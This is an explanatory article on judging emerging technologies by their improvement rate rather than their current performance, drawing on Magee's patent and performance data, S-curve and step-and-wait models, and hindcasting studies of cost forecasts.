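# Improvement rate rather than current level as the signal of a rising technology

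## Level, rate and returns to effort

A new technology usually starts out worse than the one it may replace. Early versions cost more, fail more often or do only part of the job, so the new technology compares badly on present performance even if its prospects are good. Engineers and economists who study technological change therefore also measure how fast each technology improves. Benson and Magee (2015) argue in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* that a technology that improves much faster than its competitor will "almost always eventually (even shortly) dominate the competitive markets", except in a few resistant niches. They also warn that past results do not always indicate future ones. If they are right, a research funder could identify a promising technology years before it beats its competitor in any test.

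The *incumbent* is the technology that now dominates a given function, such as generating electricity. A *challenger* serves the same function using different principles and does not yet dominate. Each belongs to a *technology domain*, which *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) defines as the inventions that achieve one function using one body of scientific principles. Solar cells and gas turbines both generate electricity but belong to separate domains. *Level* means performance on a stated metric at one date.

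Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, separates function (what a device does) from performance (how well it does it). Performance is measured with a *functional performance metric*, which divides output by input, as in watts per kilogram or bits per second per dollar. Raw output can rise just because a machine is bigger, and dividing by cost or mass removes much of that effect. Benson and Magee also want the metric to include whatever affects the decision to buy, and for solar panels they use watts per dollar.

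### The improvement rate

Performance in many domains follows, to a fair approximation, an exponential path:

q = q0 exp(k(t − t0))

Here q is performance at time t, q0 is performance at a reference date t0, and k is the *improvement rate*, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of performance. The yearly gain is exp(k) − 1, which is 5.1% at k = 0.05, close to k itself, but 40% at k = 0.34. The doubling time is 0.69/k years, so performance doubles every year at k = 0.69.

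It is easy to confuse k with the yearly percentage gain. Benson's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, gives Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) as both about 36% a year and a doubling every two years. Doubling in two years means k = 0.35 and a yearly gain of 41%, so the 36% figure is closer to k than to the percentage gain.

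Researchers estimate k by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of performance figures from a span of years. Singh and colleagues favour record-setting points, which no earlier product had matched, because they want to follow the whole domain rather than one company's product line. They treat k as roughly constant within a domain. This is an approximation, since *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports doubling times that shrink over time.

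A technology with a higher current level can have a lower rate of improvement. In an invented example, the incumbent starts at 100 and gains 5% a year, while the challenger starts at 10 and gains 40% a year.

| Year | Incumbent | Challenger | Challenger ÷ incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 105.0 | 14.0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 110.3 | 19.6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 115.8 | 27.4 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 121.6 | 38.4 | 0.32 |
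| 5 | 127.6 | 53.8 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 134.0 | 75.3 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 140.7 | 105.4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 147.7 | 147.6 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 155.1 | 206.6 | 1.33 |

The challenger ranks second every year through year eight, though by then it is only just behind. The difference between their levels is even more misleading, since it grows from 90 to 91 in the first year. But the ratio of the challenger's level to the leader's rises by a third every year, starting with the first.

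The crossing comes at

t = ln(incumbent's level ÷ challenger's level) ÷ (challenger's k − incumbent's k)

which here is 8.0 years. The starting gap enters only through its logarithm, so a challenger a hundred times worse than the incumbent would need sixteen years, not eighty. Errors in the rate cost more. If the challenger really gains 30% a year, the crossing moves to nearly eleven years, and at 20% it moves to seventeen.

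Real measurements also scatter, which can obscure a slow trend for a long time. Magee points out that Gordon Moore worked in a field where performance rose tenfold in three and a half years. An engineer in batteries or turbines would have needed a career of about forty years to see as much change. The rate is therefore much easier to estimate early for technologies that improve quickly than for those that improve slowly.

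### Four slopes

Time is not the only thing one can divide a gain by. One can also ask how much performance improves per unit of research effort, per unit produced or, for AI models, per unit of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When the input in question grows at a steady percentage, a simple identity ties each of these slopes to the yearly one:

doublings of performance per year = doublings of performance per doubling of the input × doublings of the input per year

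Two technologies can thus share a yearly rate and differ in everything behind it.

In research, *returns to effort* are the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that returns are 1 if doubling the input doubles the output, and 2 if it quadruples the output. The idea comes up mostly in arguments about AI research, but it applies to any area of technology, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

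Suppose two challengers each quadruple their performance in four years, a gain of 41% a year. The first doubles its cumulative research effort to do this, from 100 researcher-years to 200. The second doubles its effort four times, from 100 to 1,600. Returns, measured as doublings of performance per doubling of effort, are therefore 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A chart of performance against time would not show this difference. If these returns hold, the next quadrupling will bring the first challenger's cumulative effort to 400 researcher-years and the second's to 25,600.

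The difference appears as soon as budgets stop growing. If each team stays at its fourth-year size, the first challenger's yearly gain falls from 41% to 34% and then 29%. The second challenger's falls to 22% and then 15%.

Economists derive the same ratio from a standard model of research, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adapts to AI. In the model, dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β), where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δR^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Returns, λ/β, then equal the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so one can estimate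 them from two trend lines. For AI efficiency, the useful output from a unit of computing on fixed tasks, Tadepalli divides growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 and gets returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Returns to effort are hard to estimate, largely because nobody observes effort, the denominator, directly. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of algorithmic efficiency in language models at about 1.1 a year, of OpenAI's staff at 0.85 and of its computing budget at 1.3. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives returns of 1.3. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the growth of effort as an average over all inputs, weighted by cost. With compute at two thirds of spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, effort grows at 1.15 and returns fall to 0.96. Tadepalli's list of Ho and Whitfill's estimates includes a third figure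 for the same technology over recent years, 1.89, which counts published papers as the input.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century. According to research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the OECD summarises, the effort behind each doubling grew nearly twentyfold over that period, so productivity per scientist fell sharply. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) asks whether it is fair to compare a percentage gain in transistors with an absolute headcount of scientists. If both are measured in doublings, transistors doubled about 25 times while effort doubled a little over four times. That is a return of about six doublings in transistors per doubling of effort, provided that cumulative effort grew in step with yearly effort. Both calculations are right, because the yearly rate of improvement held steady but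 required more and more people to sustain.

The experience curve, or Wright's law, describes the slope per unit produced, with cost falling by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that when production grows at a steady rate, this law and a plain exponential in time fit the data equally well, because the yearly slope is the experience exponent times the growth rate of cumulative production. Suppose the costs of two hypothetical products both fall 20% per doubling. If cumulative production doubles every two years for the first and every ten years for the second, their costs fall by 10.6% and 2.2% a year respectively. Causation can also run the other way, since a falling price attracts buyers and so raises production.

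For language models, improvement per unit of training compute is expressed as a scaling exponent, which relates a model's prediction error to the compute used to train it. A model family can seem to improve quickly over time only because its builders multiply their training compute every year. Chan and colleagues warn that research progress and compute grew together, so estimates may credit research with gains that compute made possible. They cite the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, which yields large gains at high compute but relatively small ones at low compute.

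In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) prefer to measure improvement against time rather than effort. Across 28 domains, the exponent they found for effort depended on whether they measured it by patents, revenue or production, but the exponent for time did not. Performance fit well against time in every domain, but against patents in fewer than half. That is a sound reason to start with k, the slope against time, though it does not show that time causes progress. A funder who wants to know what happens if the money stops needs the slope against effort.

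### On its own terms, and on parts of the task

Measuring a challenger *on its own terms* means comparing it with its earlier versions on one fixed metric, rather than with the incumbent. The incumbent may hardly compete on that metric. For example, a bedside blood test that is less precise than the laboratory's might still be worth tracking on results per hour.

Rates have a practical advantage in such comparisons because a different choice of metric or threshold often changes the level but not the rate. Singh and colleagues take the improvement rate k to be about the same for different performance metrics within a domain. Tadepalli gives an example from AI evaluation, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a set probability. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% changes the horizon but not its doubling time. A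 common yardstick is needed only to estimate when one technology will overtake another.

A *sub-task* is a part of the whole job that can be scored separately. Scoring sub-tasks helps most when the whole job fails unless every part succeeds. If such a job has five independent steps, and success on each step climbs from 40% to 60% to 80%, success on the whole job goes from 1% to 8% to 33%. Someone watching only the finished job would see almost no progress during the first increase, although each step's success rate had risen by half.

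Progress on the parts of a job can also overstate progress on the whole. If four steps succeed 99% of the time and the fifth stays at 20%, the average step succeeds 83% of the time, but the whole job succeeds only 19% of the time. In practice, parts also improve at different rates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given language-model capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the capability. A single sub-task picked because it improves quickly can therefore give a misleading rate for the whole job.

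### What the argument assumes

Inferring from a challenger's higher improvement rate k that it will overtake the incumbent also requires assuming that the rate will persist, that the metric tracks what users value, that the gain did not come from a surge of effort, and that the challenger will not hit a ceiling below the incumbent's level.

Whether the challenger catches up depends mostly on how long its faster improvement lasts. If the challenger in the table slowed to 5% a year after year five, it would stay at 42% of the incumbent's level permanently. The consultant Richard Foster's S-curve, in which improvement starts slowly, speeds up and then slows as effort accumulates, predicts a slowdown of this general kind.

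What users value can make the forecast wrong in either direction. A challenger may improve for decades on a measure no buyer cares about, or it may win before it matches the incumbent because buyers need only so much performance. Christensen and Rosenbloom (2014), in *Explaining the Attacker's Advantage*, describe entrants that first serve different users in emerging markets. Performance there can improve faster than established customers' demands rise, and the entrants then move into the established market. In the invented example, if established customers needed only 50 units, the challenger would be good enough in year five, three years before it matched the incumbent.

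Comparisons across industries offer mild reassurance that spending alone does not produce a high rate of improvement. Magee reports that between 1965 and 2004, annual research spending rose from $125 million to $28 billion in integrated circuits and from $150 million to $51 billion in pharmaceuticals. Performance improved by about 35% a year in circuits but by less than 1% in drugs. Magee suspects that spending follows success, since better products bring in revenue that pays for research. Within one young field, however, a few years of doubling budgets can still produce a steep line that flattens when the budgets do, as in the case with returns of 0.5.

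A challenger's ceiling matters relative to the level the incumbent will reach. A challenger that topped out at 120 would pass the incumbent's starting level of 100 but never catch the incumbent if it had improved beyond 120 by then. Physics can sometimes suggest where a ceiling lies. Magee observes that designs which improve by growing run into human and earthly limits, as a wind turbine ten kilometres high would, while designs which improve by shrinking may have much further to go. Early data are a poor guide to the limit. Magee fitted a levelling-off curve to Moore's original figures and got a ceiling below 10,000, although the actual number had by then reached about a billion.

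## Measured improvement rates for thirty technologies

In 2003 Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to measure how fast other technologies were improving compared with Moore's law. According to MIT News' *Patents forecast technological change* (2015), he had noticed that many were improving more slowly and wanted to quantify the difference. He had to study each technology separately, because each needed its own metric and its own search for old performance data.

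Magee and Heebyung Koh first sorted technologies by function alone: storing, transporting or transforming either information or energy. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), they assembled more than a hundred years of data for each energy function, having already studied information technology in the same way. Performance grew exponentially in both fields, by 19–37% a year for information and 3–13% for energy. They found no sudden jumps, even where one technology displaced another, and no clear levelling-off.

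This kind of series follows whichever technology is ahead, so it cannot show a lagging technology that is improving faster. Magee's group later split each function by scientific principle, so incandescent lamps and light-emitting diodes (LEDs), for example, have separate series.

Chip makers planned around Moore's law, and that may have helped it come true. In 2008 Magee doubted that this was the main explanation. More than 40 long data series showed exponential growth, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year, and nobody had predicted any of them except Moore's. Computing had also improved about ten-million-fold before Moore made his prediction.

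### From performance data to a rate

Magee's group collects performance figures and their dates from scientific articles, magazines and industry reports. The researchers keep only the figures that beat all earlier ones. If the series is long enough, they also drop figures from before 1976, when their patent data begin. They then fit a line to the logarithms of the remaining figures over time, and its slope is the improvement rate, k.

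In an invented series of 10, 14, 12, 20, 19 and 28 over six successive years, the method keeps 10, 14, 20 and 28, which gives a slope of 0.20. Keeping all six points gives 0.19, so the filter hardly matters here.

Counting only records matters more when progress stalls. A stretch without a new record appears only as a gap between two points, or not at all if it comes at the end of the series. Such stretches are common. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in fields from structural biology to Formula 1 racing, and found that most attempts were concentrated in long periods of stasis. *On the records* (2017), a study of record-breaking in sport, games, biology and technology, also found that record times alone can obscure the underlying structure in marathon running.

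### The thirty rates

Triulzi and Magee (2020) compiled the group's series in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. They report 398 performance observations, but their counts for the individual domains add up to 389. The points and years below describe each full series, and the fitted line may use only part of it. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of performance that the fitted line accounts for.

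| Domain | Metric | Points | Years | k | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | kbit/s × km per $ million | 13 | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 0.93 |
| Wireless telecommunication | kbit/s | 15 | 1970–2009 | 0.504 | 0.86 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | resolution per second per $ | 6 | 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 0.88 |
| Semiconductor memory | transistors per chip | 20 | 1959–2007 | 0.432 | 0.98 |
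| 3D printing | speed × build volume ÷ (layer thickness × machine size × cost) | 5 | 1991–2006 | 0.376 | 0.92 |
| Computed tomography | resolution ÷ scan time | 13 | 1971–2006 | 0.367 | 0.78 |
| Processors | transistors per chip | 12 | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 0.97 |
| LED lighting | lumens per lamp | 15 | 1972–2009 | 0.362 | 0.97 |
| Electronic computation | computations per second | 19 | 1943–2007 | 0.330 | 0.90 |
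| Magnetic storage | Mbit per cm³ | 23 | 1970–2003 | 0.319 | 0.88 |
| Genome sequencing | base pairs per $ | 7 | 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 0.91 |
| Optical storage | Mbit per cm³ | 15 | 1981–2004 | 0.271 | 0.95 |
| Photolithography | area per hour ÷ accuracy | 11 | 1962–1986 | 0.240 | 0.85 |
| Camera sensitivity | voltage per unit area | 11 | 1987–2008 | 0.156 | 0.99 |
| Electric power transmission | watts × km | 10 | 1889–1983 | 0.149 | 0.92 |
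| Capacitors | Wh per kg | 9 | 1970–2005 | 0.146 | 0.97 |
| Fuel cells | kW per $ | 5 | 1970–1996 | 0.144 | 0.99 |
| Electrical telecommunication | kbit/s per $ million | 10 | 1858–1983 | 0.143 | 0.90 |
| Passenger aircraft | passengers × miles per hour | 12 | 1926–1975 | 0.122 | 0.98 |
| Solar cells | watts per $ | 35 | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| Superconductors | critical temperature | 7 | 1970–1995 | 0.095 | 0.73 |
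| Wind turbines | watts per $ | 8 | 1970–2011 | 0.092 | 0.93 |
| Flywheels | kWh per kg | 7 | 1975–2003 | 0.090 | 0.92 |
| Batteries | Wh per kg | 13 | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 0.95 |
| Combustion engines | watts per kg | 24 | 1896–2002 | 0.057 | 0.82 |
| Permanent magnets | kJ per m³ | 18 | 1917–2008 | 0.048 | 0.96 |
| Incandescent lighting | 1,000 lumen-hours per $ | 9 | 1883–1990 | 0.045 | 0.93 |
| Milling machines | horsepower ÷ accuracy | 6 | 1939–2012 | 0.034 | 0.96 |
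| Electric motors | watts per kg | 11 | 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 0.84 |
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 20 | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 0.80 |

The fastest-improving technology in the table doubles its performance in about 13 months, and the slowest takes 58 years. The median rate is about 0.15 per year, which doubles performance in just under five years. Every energy technology improves more slowly than that, which agrees with what Koh and Magee had found using a different method.

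The fits have an R² of at least 0.90 in 21 of the 30 domains and never below 0.73. But records can only rise, so a rising line will fit them fairly well almost regardless of the underlying process. A high R² from a handful of points also leaves the slope uncertain. For 3D printing, five points and an R² of 0.92 give a 95% interval for k of about 0.17 to 0.58, or a doubling time between fourteen months and four years. The interval is 0.23 to 0.72 for magnetic resonance imaging and a narrower 0.53 to 0.77 for optical telecommunication. These intervals assume independent errors, but successive records are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

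The superconductor series has seven points and ends in 1995. According to the research group AI Impacts, the record temperature at which a material superconducts did not rise for 27 years from 1988. At k = 0.095, it would have risen thirteenfold in that time.

The choice of source can change a rate as much as the choice of years. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) reports rates from 0.012 to 0.024, depending on whether the yields come from patents or state field trials. Growing conditions affect yields far more than a year of progress does. One variety yielded 119 bushels an acre at one Illinois site and 180 at another, a difference equal to 34 years of progress at 0.012. For batteries, Benson's thesis gave about 3.4% a year, half the rate in the later dataset.

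The group also prefers metrics that divide output by a resource, but several of its metrics don't. Passengers times speed will rise if airlines buy bigger aircraft, and lumens per lamp will rise if manufacturers make bigger lamps, so k may partly measure growth in size for these domains.

### Lamps, cables and disks

The table includes three pairs of domains in which both technologies serve the same function. In lighting, the incumbent's rate is 0.045 and the challenger's is 0.362, so incandescent lamps doubled their performance every 15 years and LEDs every 1.9. But the two metrics are not comparable, because one measures light per dollar and the other light per lamp, so we can't use these rates to predict when LEDs would become the cheaper source of light.

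Improvement rates can help an early observer spot a rising technology. An ordinary 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens, and the first LEDs gave a tiny fraction of one lumen. Judging by current level alone, an observer in 1982 would have dismissed the LED as an indicator light. But at the fitted rates, LED output per lamp had risen 37-fold in the previous ten years, while light per dollar from bulbs had risen by 57%. Even if half the LED's rate came from bigger devices, LEDs would still have been improving four times as fast as bulbs.

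At an improvement rate of 0.362, an LED giving a thousandth of a lumen needs about 38 years to reach 800 lumens. An investor in 1972 who read the rate correctly would still have waited decades for LEDs to replace the household bulb, though LEDs could earn money in displays and signals long before that.

Electrical and optical telecommunication have rates of 0.143 and 0.651. Their metrics are closer, since both divide data rate by cost, but the optical one also multiplies by distance, which inflates the optical rate if links grew longer. Longer links cannot explain the whole difference, because distance would have had to grow by 66% a year, or about 1,200-fold between 1988 and 2002, which the size of the Earth rules out.

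The dates are a bigger problem, because the electrical series stops in 1983 and the optical one starts in 1988, when fibre was already in commercial service. The National Academies' *Harnessing Light* (1998) described fibre as the technology of choice for long-distance transmission, ahead of coaxial cable and satellite on both cost and performance. By then, both level and improvement rate favoured fibre. The 0.651 rate describes a technology that had already overtaken its rivals or was about to. Testing whether the rate gives early warning would require figures from the 1970s, when fibre was still behind.

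Magnetic and optical storage are the only pair with identical units, megabits per cubic centimetre. In the mid-1980s, a comparison of capacity favoured optical storage, the newer technology. A CD-ROM held about 650 megabytes, while a personal computer's hard disk held ten or twenty. But magnetic storage improved faster, at 0.319 compared with 0.271 for optical storage, so the optical disc's lead was not growing, and hard disks kept their place in computers.

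An observer probably could not have concluded much from this. The optical series begins in 1981, so a line fitted in 1985 would have rested on a few points. Even with the full series, the difference in rates, 0.048, is within the margin of error. At that difference, the magnetic disk would need 48 years to make up a tenfold deficit. Allowing for the error in both slopes, it could catch up in about 20 years at the earliest, or never.

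The magnetic rate also varied. An article from the electronics company Sharp says hard-disk storage density grew by about 60% a year for many years, 100% a year from 1998 to 2002, and 30–40% a year soon after. Those rates correspond to k of about 0.47, 0.69 and 0.26–0.34. A line fitted to the four fastest years would have given more than twice the long-run rate in the table.

### Why some technologies improve faster

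Koh and Magee suspected that the difference between information and energy technologies came from their design. Engineers can divide an information device into modules and improve each separately. Energy devices lose power at every join, so their parts have to match, and a change to one forces changes to others.

Basnet and Magee (2016) turned this into a model in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. It starts with a pool of design ideas that all technologies share. In each period every idea pairs with another, and each pair produces a new idea with probability P. With N ideas there are N/2 pairs, so the pool gains PN/2 ideas and grows at a rate g = ln(1 + P/2). At P = 0.25, g is 0.118. The pool grows exponentially because new ideas can be combined too.

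If no idea may use the same basic principle twice, n basic principles allow at most 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 31 for five principles and over a million for twenty. Once all of these have been used, growth stops until scientists discover another principle. In simulations that began with five principles and received new ones slowly, g fell to between 0.04 and 0.055, and growth halted for long periods.

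Engineers draw on the pool more successfully in some technologies than in others, for two reasons. The first is that a product's components interact. Let d be the number of components that change when an engineer alters one, counting the altered component itself. Engineers can use a new idea only if it improves the whole product, which is less likely the more components it changes. The model, which builds on earlier work by James McNerney and colleagues, implies that usable ideas accumulate at the rate g/d.

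The other is scaling, meaning how strongly performance responds to a change in a key dimension. Making transistors smaller raises their speed in proportion and the number that fit in an area by the square, so computations per second per unit volume rise with the cube. Cutting the feature size by 10% improves performance by 37%. A combustion engine gains from being larger, because it loses heat through its surface, but a 10% increase in size raises power per unit volume by 10% at most. If A is the size of this exponent, the improvement rate is

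k = A × g ÷ d

With g at 0.118, a chip with A = 3 and d = 1 would improve at 0.35, and an engine with A = 1 and d = 2 at 0.06. The values of g and d were chosen to bring these rates close to the measured 0.363 and 0.057, so the match proves nothing. The physics of scaling does give chips a threefold to fourfold advantage. The measured advantage is 6.4-fold, so interactions must account for the remaining factor of about two.

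Basnet and Magee think d could plausibly range from 1 to 6. Together with scaling, that would cover the 22-fold range of rates in the original 28 domains, but not the 54-fold range that results from including hybrid corn. A model of components may be a poor fit for crop breeding.

*Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) tested the part about interactions. The same researchers counted six words that tend to signal design conflicts ("prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome") in the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 domains. The model predicts that k should rise with the inverse of this count. The correlation was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which accounts for about a third of the variation in rates, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in twenty random subsets of 14 domains. Word counts are a crude measure, and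 they failed completely for genome sequencing, where chemical formulas fill the patents. Nobody has tested the scaling part on more than a couple of technologies, and Basnet and Magee say a test would need at least ten.

In *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, Woo and Magee (2017) examined 18 products, from the car to medical scanners, that reached over half of their potential US buyers. Sales to new buyers slowed as markets filled, but technical improvement did not. This is evidence against the rival explanation that improvement comes from new firms competing in a young market, because improvement should then slow once most buyers have the product and competition eases. Products from faster-improving domains also spread faster, especially early on, which is some evidence that k reflects something buyers care about.

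### Time or effort

Magee and colleagues prefer to measure improvement against time rather than effort, partly because the exponent relating performance to effort depends on the measure of effort. If performance grows at rate k and effort at rate e, the exponent is k/e, a relation named after the technology scholar Devendra Sahal. With k at 0.3 a year, the exponent is 3 if the measure is patents and they grow at 0.1, but 1.5 if the measure is revenue and it grows at 0.2.

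Sahal's relation held well for domains in which performance and effort both grew smoothly, but in 9 of the 28 domains R² for performance against patents was below 0.5. Where patenting did not grow exponentially, the power law gave poor estimates, yet performance still rose exponentially with time. If research effort drove performance by a fixed power law, performance should have risen unevenly where effort did.

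That argument depends on how well patents measure effort, and they can be misleading. Barry and colleagues found that patenting practice in hybrid corn changed from 2008, which distorted their patent-based estimate of k. Companies may file more or fewer patents for legal or commercial reasons without changing how much research they do.

A bigger research field does not necessarily improve faster. The 28-domain data contain 251 patents for 3D printing and 149,491 for processors, yet the two improved at almost the same rate, 0.376 and 0.363. Magee and colleagues see a use for experience curves where one factory makes a single design, because workers there learn by repetition. Plotting improvement against time works better for a succession of new designs.

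These findings don't imply that k would stay the same if research effort stopped growing. Basnet and Magee's model produces exponential growth only because the number of attempts at invention rises with the number of ideas, an assumption they support with the long growth of patents, research spending and engineering graduates. If the number of attempts didn't rise, a pool of 100 ideas that gains 12 a year would grow by 12% in the first year but only 5.5% in the eleventh, and the improvement rate of every technology that draws on the pool would fall too.

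## Whether an improvement rate persists

Researchers disagree about whether a technology's improvement rate will last. A technology may follow an S-curve, jump in steps after long waits, or improve at a steady rate with random noise. A flat early record could therefore mean that a challenger is in the slow opening phase of an S-curve, is between steps, or has a low steady rate.

### The S-curve

Managers know the S-curve mainly through Foster's *Innovation* (1986). The curve plots performance against cumulative effort, not time. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) explains its shape by what researchers do at each stage. At first they explore. They run experiments, reach dead ends and learn which designs are worth pursuing, while measured performance hardly improves. Later they exploit what they have learned, and each unit of effort brings a larger gain. Gains shrink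 again as the design nears a physical limit.

Phthalic anhydride, a chemical used in paints and plastics, is a textbook case of an improvement rate that did not last. According to Murray (2008), in the MIT course *Managing Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, scientists at several companies spent about 100 person-years between 1940 and 1958 on better ways to make it from naphthalene, and yields rose steadily. By 1972 they had spent another 70 person-years and gained little. A rival raw material, orthoxylene, gave 1.4 pounds of product per pound, compared with 1.2 for naphthalene, but it cost too much until oil refiners began to produce more of it in the early 1960s.

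If Foster is right, a young challenger may look hopeless just when its researchers are learning most. A small budget prolongs this period. Suppose a technology needs 50 researcher-years of groundwork before its performance rises. A team of five would see no improvement for ten years, while a team of fifty would see none for only one. Flat performance over time therefore means little until one knows how much effort has gone into the technology.

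The slow start of an S-curve comes partly from plotting performance on a linear scale. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic, in which the improvement rate is k = r(1 − q/L), where q is performance, L is the ceiling and r is a constant. This rate is highest at the beginning. With steady effort, a ceiling of 100, a starting level of 1 and r = 0.4, performance rises from 1 to 1.5 in the first year and from 45 to 55 in the twelfth. The twelfth year's gain is about twenty times as large in units, but only 22% in percentage terms, compared with 48% in the first year. An S-shape on a linear scale therefore doesn't imply a low early k. Early k is low only if percentage gains are also small at first, as they might be during a long period of exploration.

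Gans and colleagues think a technology's improvement curve depends on how long each company chooses to explore, and doubt that it is a property of the technology itself. In the late 2000s, Better Place and Tesla both bet on lithium-ion batteries for electric cars. Better Place built its business around existing batteries, with stations to swap them, and failed in 2013 after selling fewer than 1,500 cars. Tesla started with a luxury model and kept developing the battery, and lithium-ion costs fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. The companies differed in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it. It does suggest tracking the best results across a whole field, because one company's rate of improvement may mostly reflect its strategy.

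The choice of horizontal axis can also create or remove a curve. Murray reproduces Clayton Christensen's 1992 data on disk drives, whose average recording density rose by a steady 34% a year from 1970 to 1989. The same densities plotted against engineering effort show increasing gains per unit of effort, and neither chart levels off. Murray recommends the S-curve for prompting questions about a technology but warns students that it is not a "magic forecasting tool".

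### Steps and waits

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who study marketing and innovation, challenged the S-curve in 2005. They traced 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance rose in irregular steps after long flat spells. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed more than once, while others never crossed.

When two technologies improve at nearly the same rate, the lead can change whenever one of them improves by a step, as happened with computer monitors. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) reports that liquid-crystal displays first beat cathode-ray tubes on resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years and took the lead for good in 2001. The fitted improvement rates were 0.21 for liquid crystal and 0.19 for tubes, a difference about as large as its standard error.

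Sood and colleagues turned the idea into a forecasting model, Step And Wait. It separately predicts the size of a technology's next step, measured in the logarithm of performance, and the wait before that step. Each prediction is a weighted average of the technology's own record and the records of other technologies, and its own record counts for more as its steps accumulate. The model can therefore forecast even a technology with no steps yet. It also adjusts for variables such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies.

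The long-run rate is the average step divided by the average wait between steps. In the model, magnetic storage takes a step of 0.35 every 1.25 years, or 0.28 a year. Optical storage takes a step of 1.28, a 3.6-fold jump, about every eleven years, or 0.12 a year. More than half of all five-year windows on optical storage would contain no step, and in those windows k would appear to be zero. A window with one step would give a k of 0.26, more than twice the long-run rate.

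Sood and colleagues tested Step And Wait on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. They held back the last five years of each series and compared Step And Wait with eight other methods, including an exponential, three S-shaped curves and a forecast of no change. Without background variables, Step And Wait's forecast for the typical technology was off by about 22%, compared with 27% for no change, 31% for the logistic curve and 57% for the exponential. Adding background variables reduced the error to 14% for Step And Wait and 35% for the exponential. Step And Wait was best or tied for best on 10 of the 25 technologies.

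The exponential was less accurate than a forecast of no change, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use k. But a no-change forecast does well over five years whenever most technologies are improving slowly or are between steps, and it can never identify a rising one. Fast-rising technologies were hard to forecast with any method. For LEDs, all eight models in the detailed comparison missed by a factor of three to four on average, and Step And Wait missed by a factor of four.

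*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026) reports a larger test, based on 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. It defines the frontier of a capability, such as a memory chip's clock speed, as the value that only the best 1% of products reach, and counts a rise of more than 26% between observations as a substantial advance. Across 29 capabilities, 49 of 63 runs of such advances (78%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, an average of 79% of the total gain came in the first year.

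These figures are less dramatic than they sound. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, only about 11% of the years contained a substantial advance. If events that rare fell at random, nearly nine in ten runs of such years would last only one year. The three-year windows always start with a large gain, which pushes up the first year's share. A capability that improved by 20% every year would never register an advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong still show that components can improve in bursts, which fits the long periods of stasis that Yin and Wang found in other fields.

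They also tried to predict which years would bring an advance. A simple model used four facts about the frontier's history. Adding twenty indicators of competition and product variety made its forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the larger model gave a 20–30% chance of an advance, one occurred only 11% of the time. They found no reliable evidence that a long wait makes an advance more likely, so an investor shouldn't assume that a stalled technology is due for one.

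### Steady rates with noise

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of output. They gathered 62 data series, each covering 10 to 39 years and many of them for chemicals, and tested six formulas.

| Formula | The logarithm of cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | time |
| Wright | cumulative production |
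| Lagged Wright | cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | the current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | the current year's production and all earlier production |
| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production |

"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" tested formulas for forecasting technology costs by hindcasting. For every possible starting year, it fitted each formula to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's formula did best, and Moore's, in which cost falls exponentially with time, came close behind. With either one, a typical forecast was off by a factor of roughly 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and nearly 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that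 the paper dropped it from the comparison.

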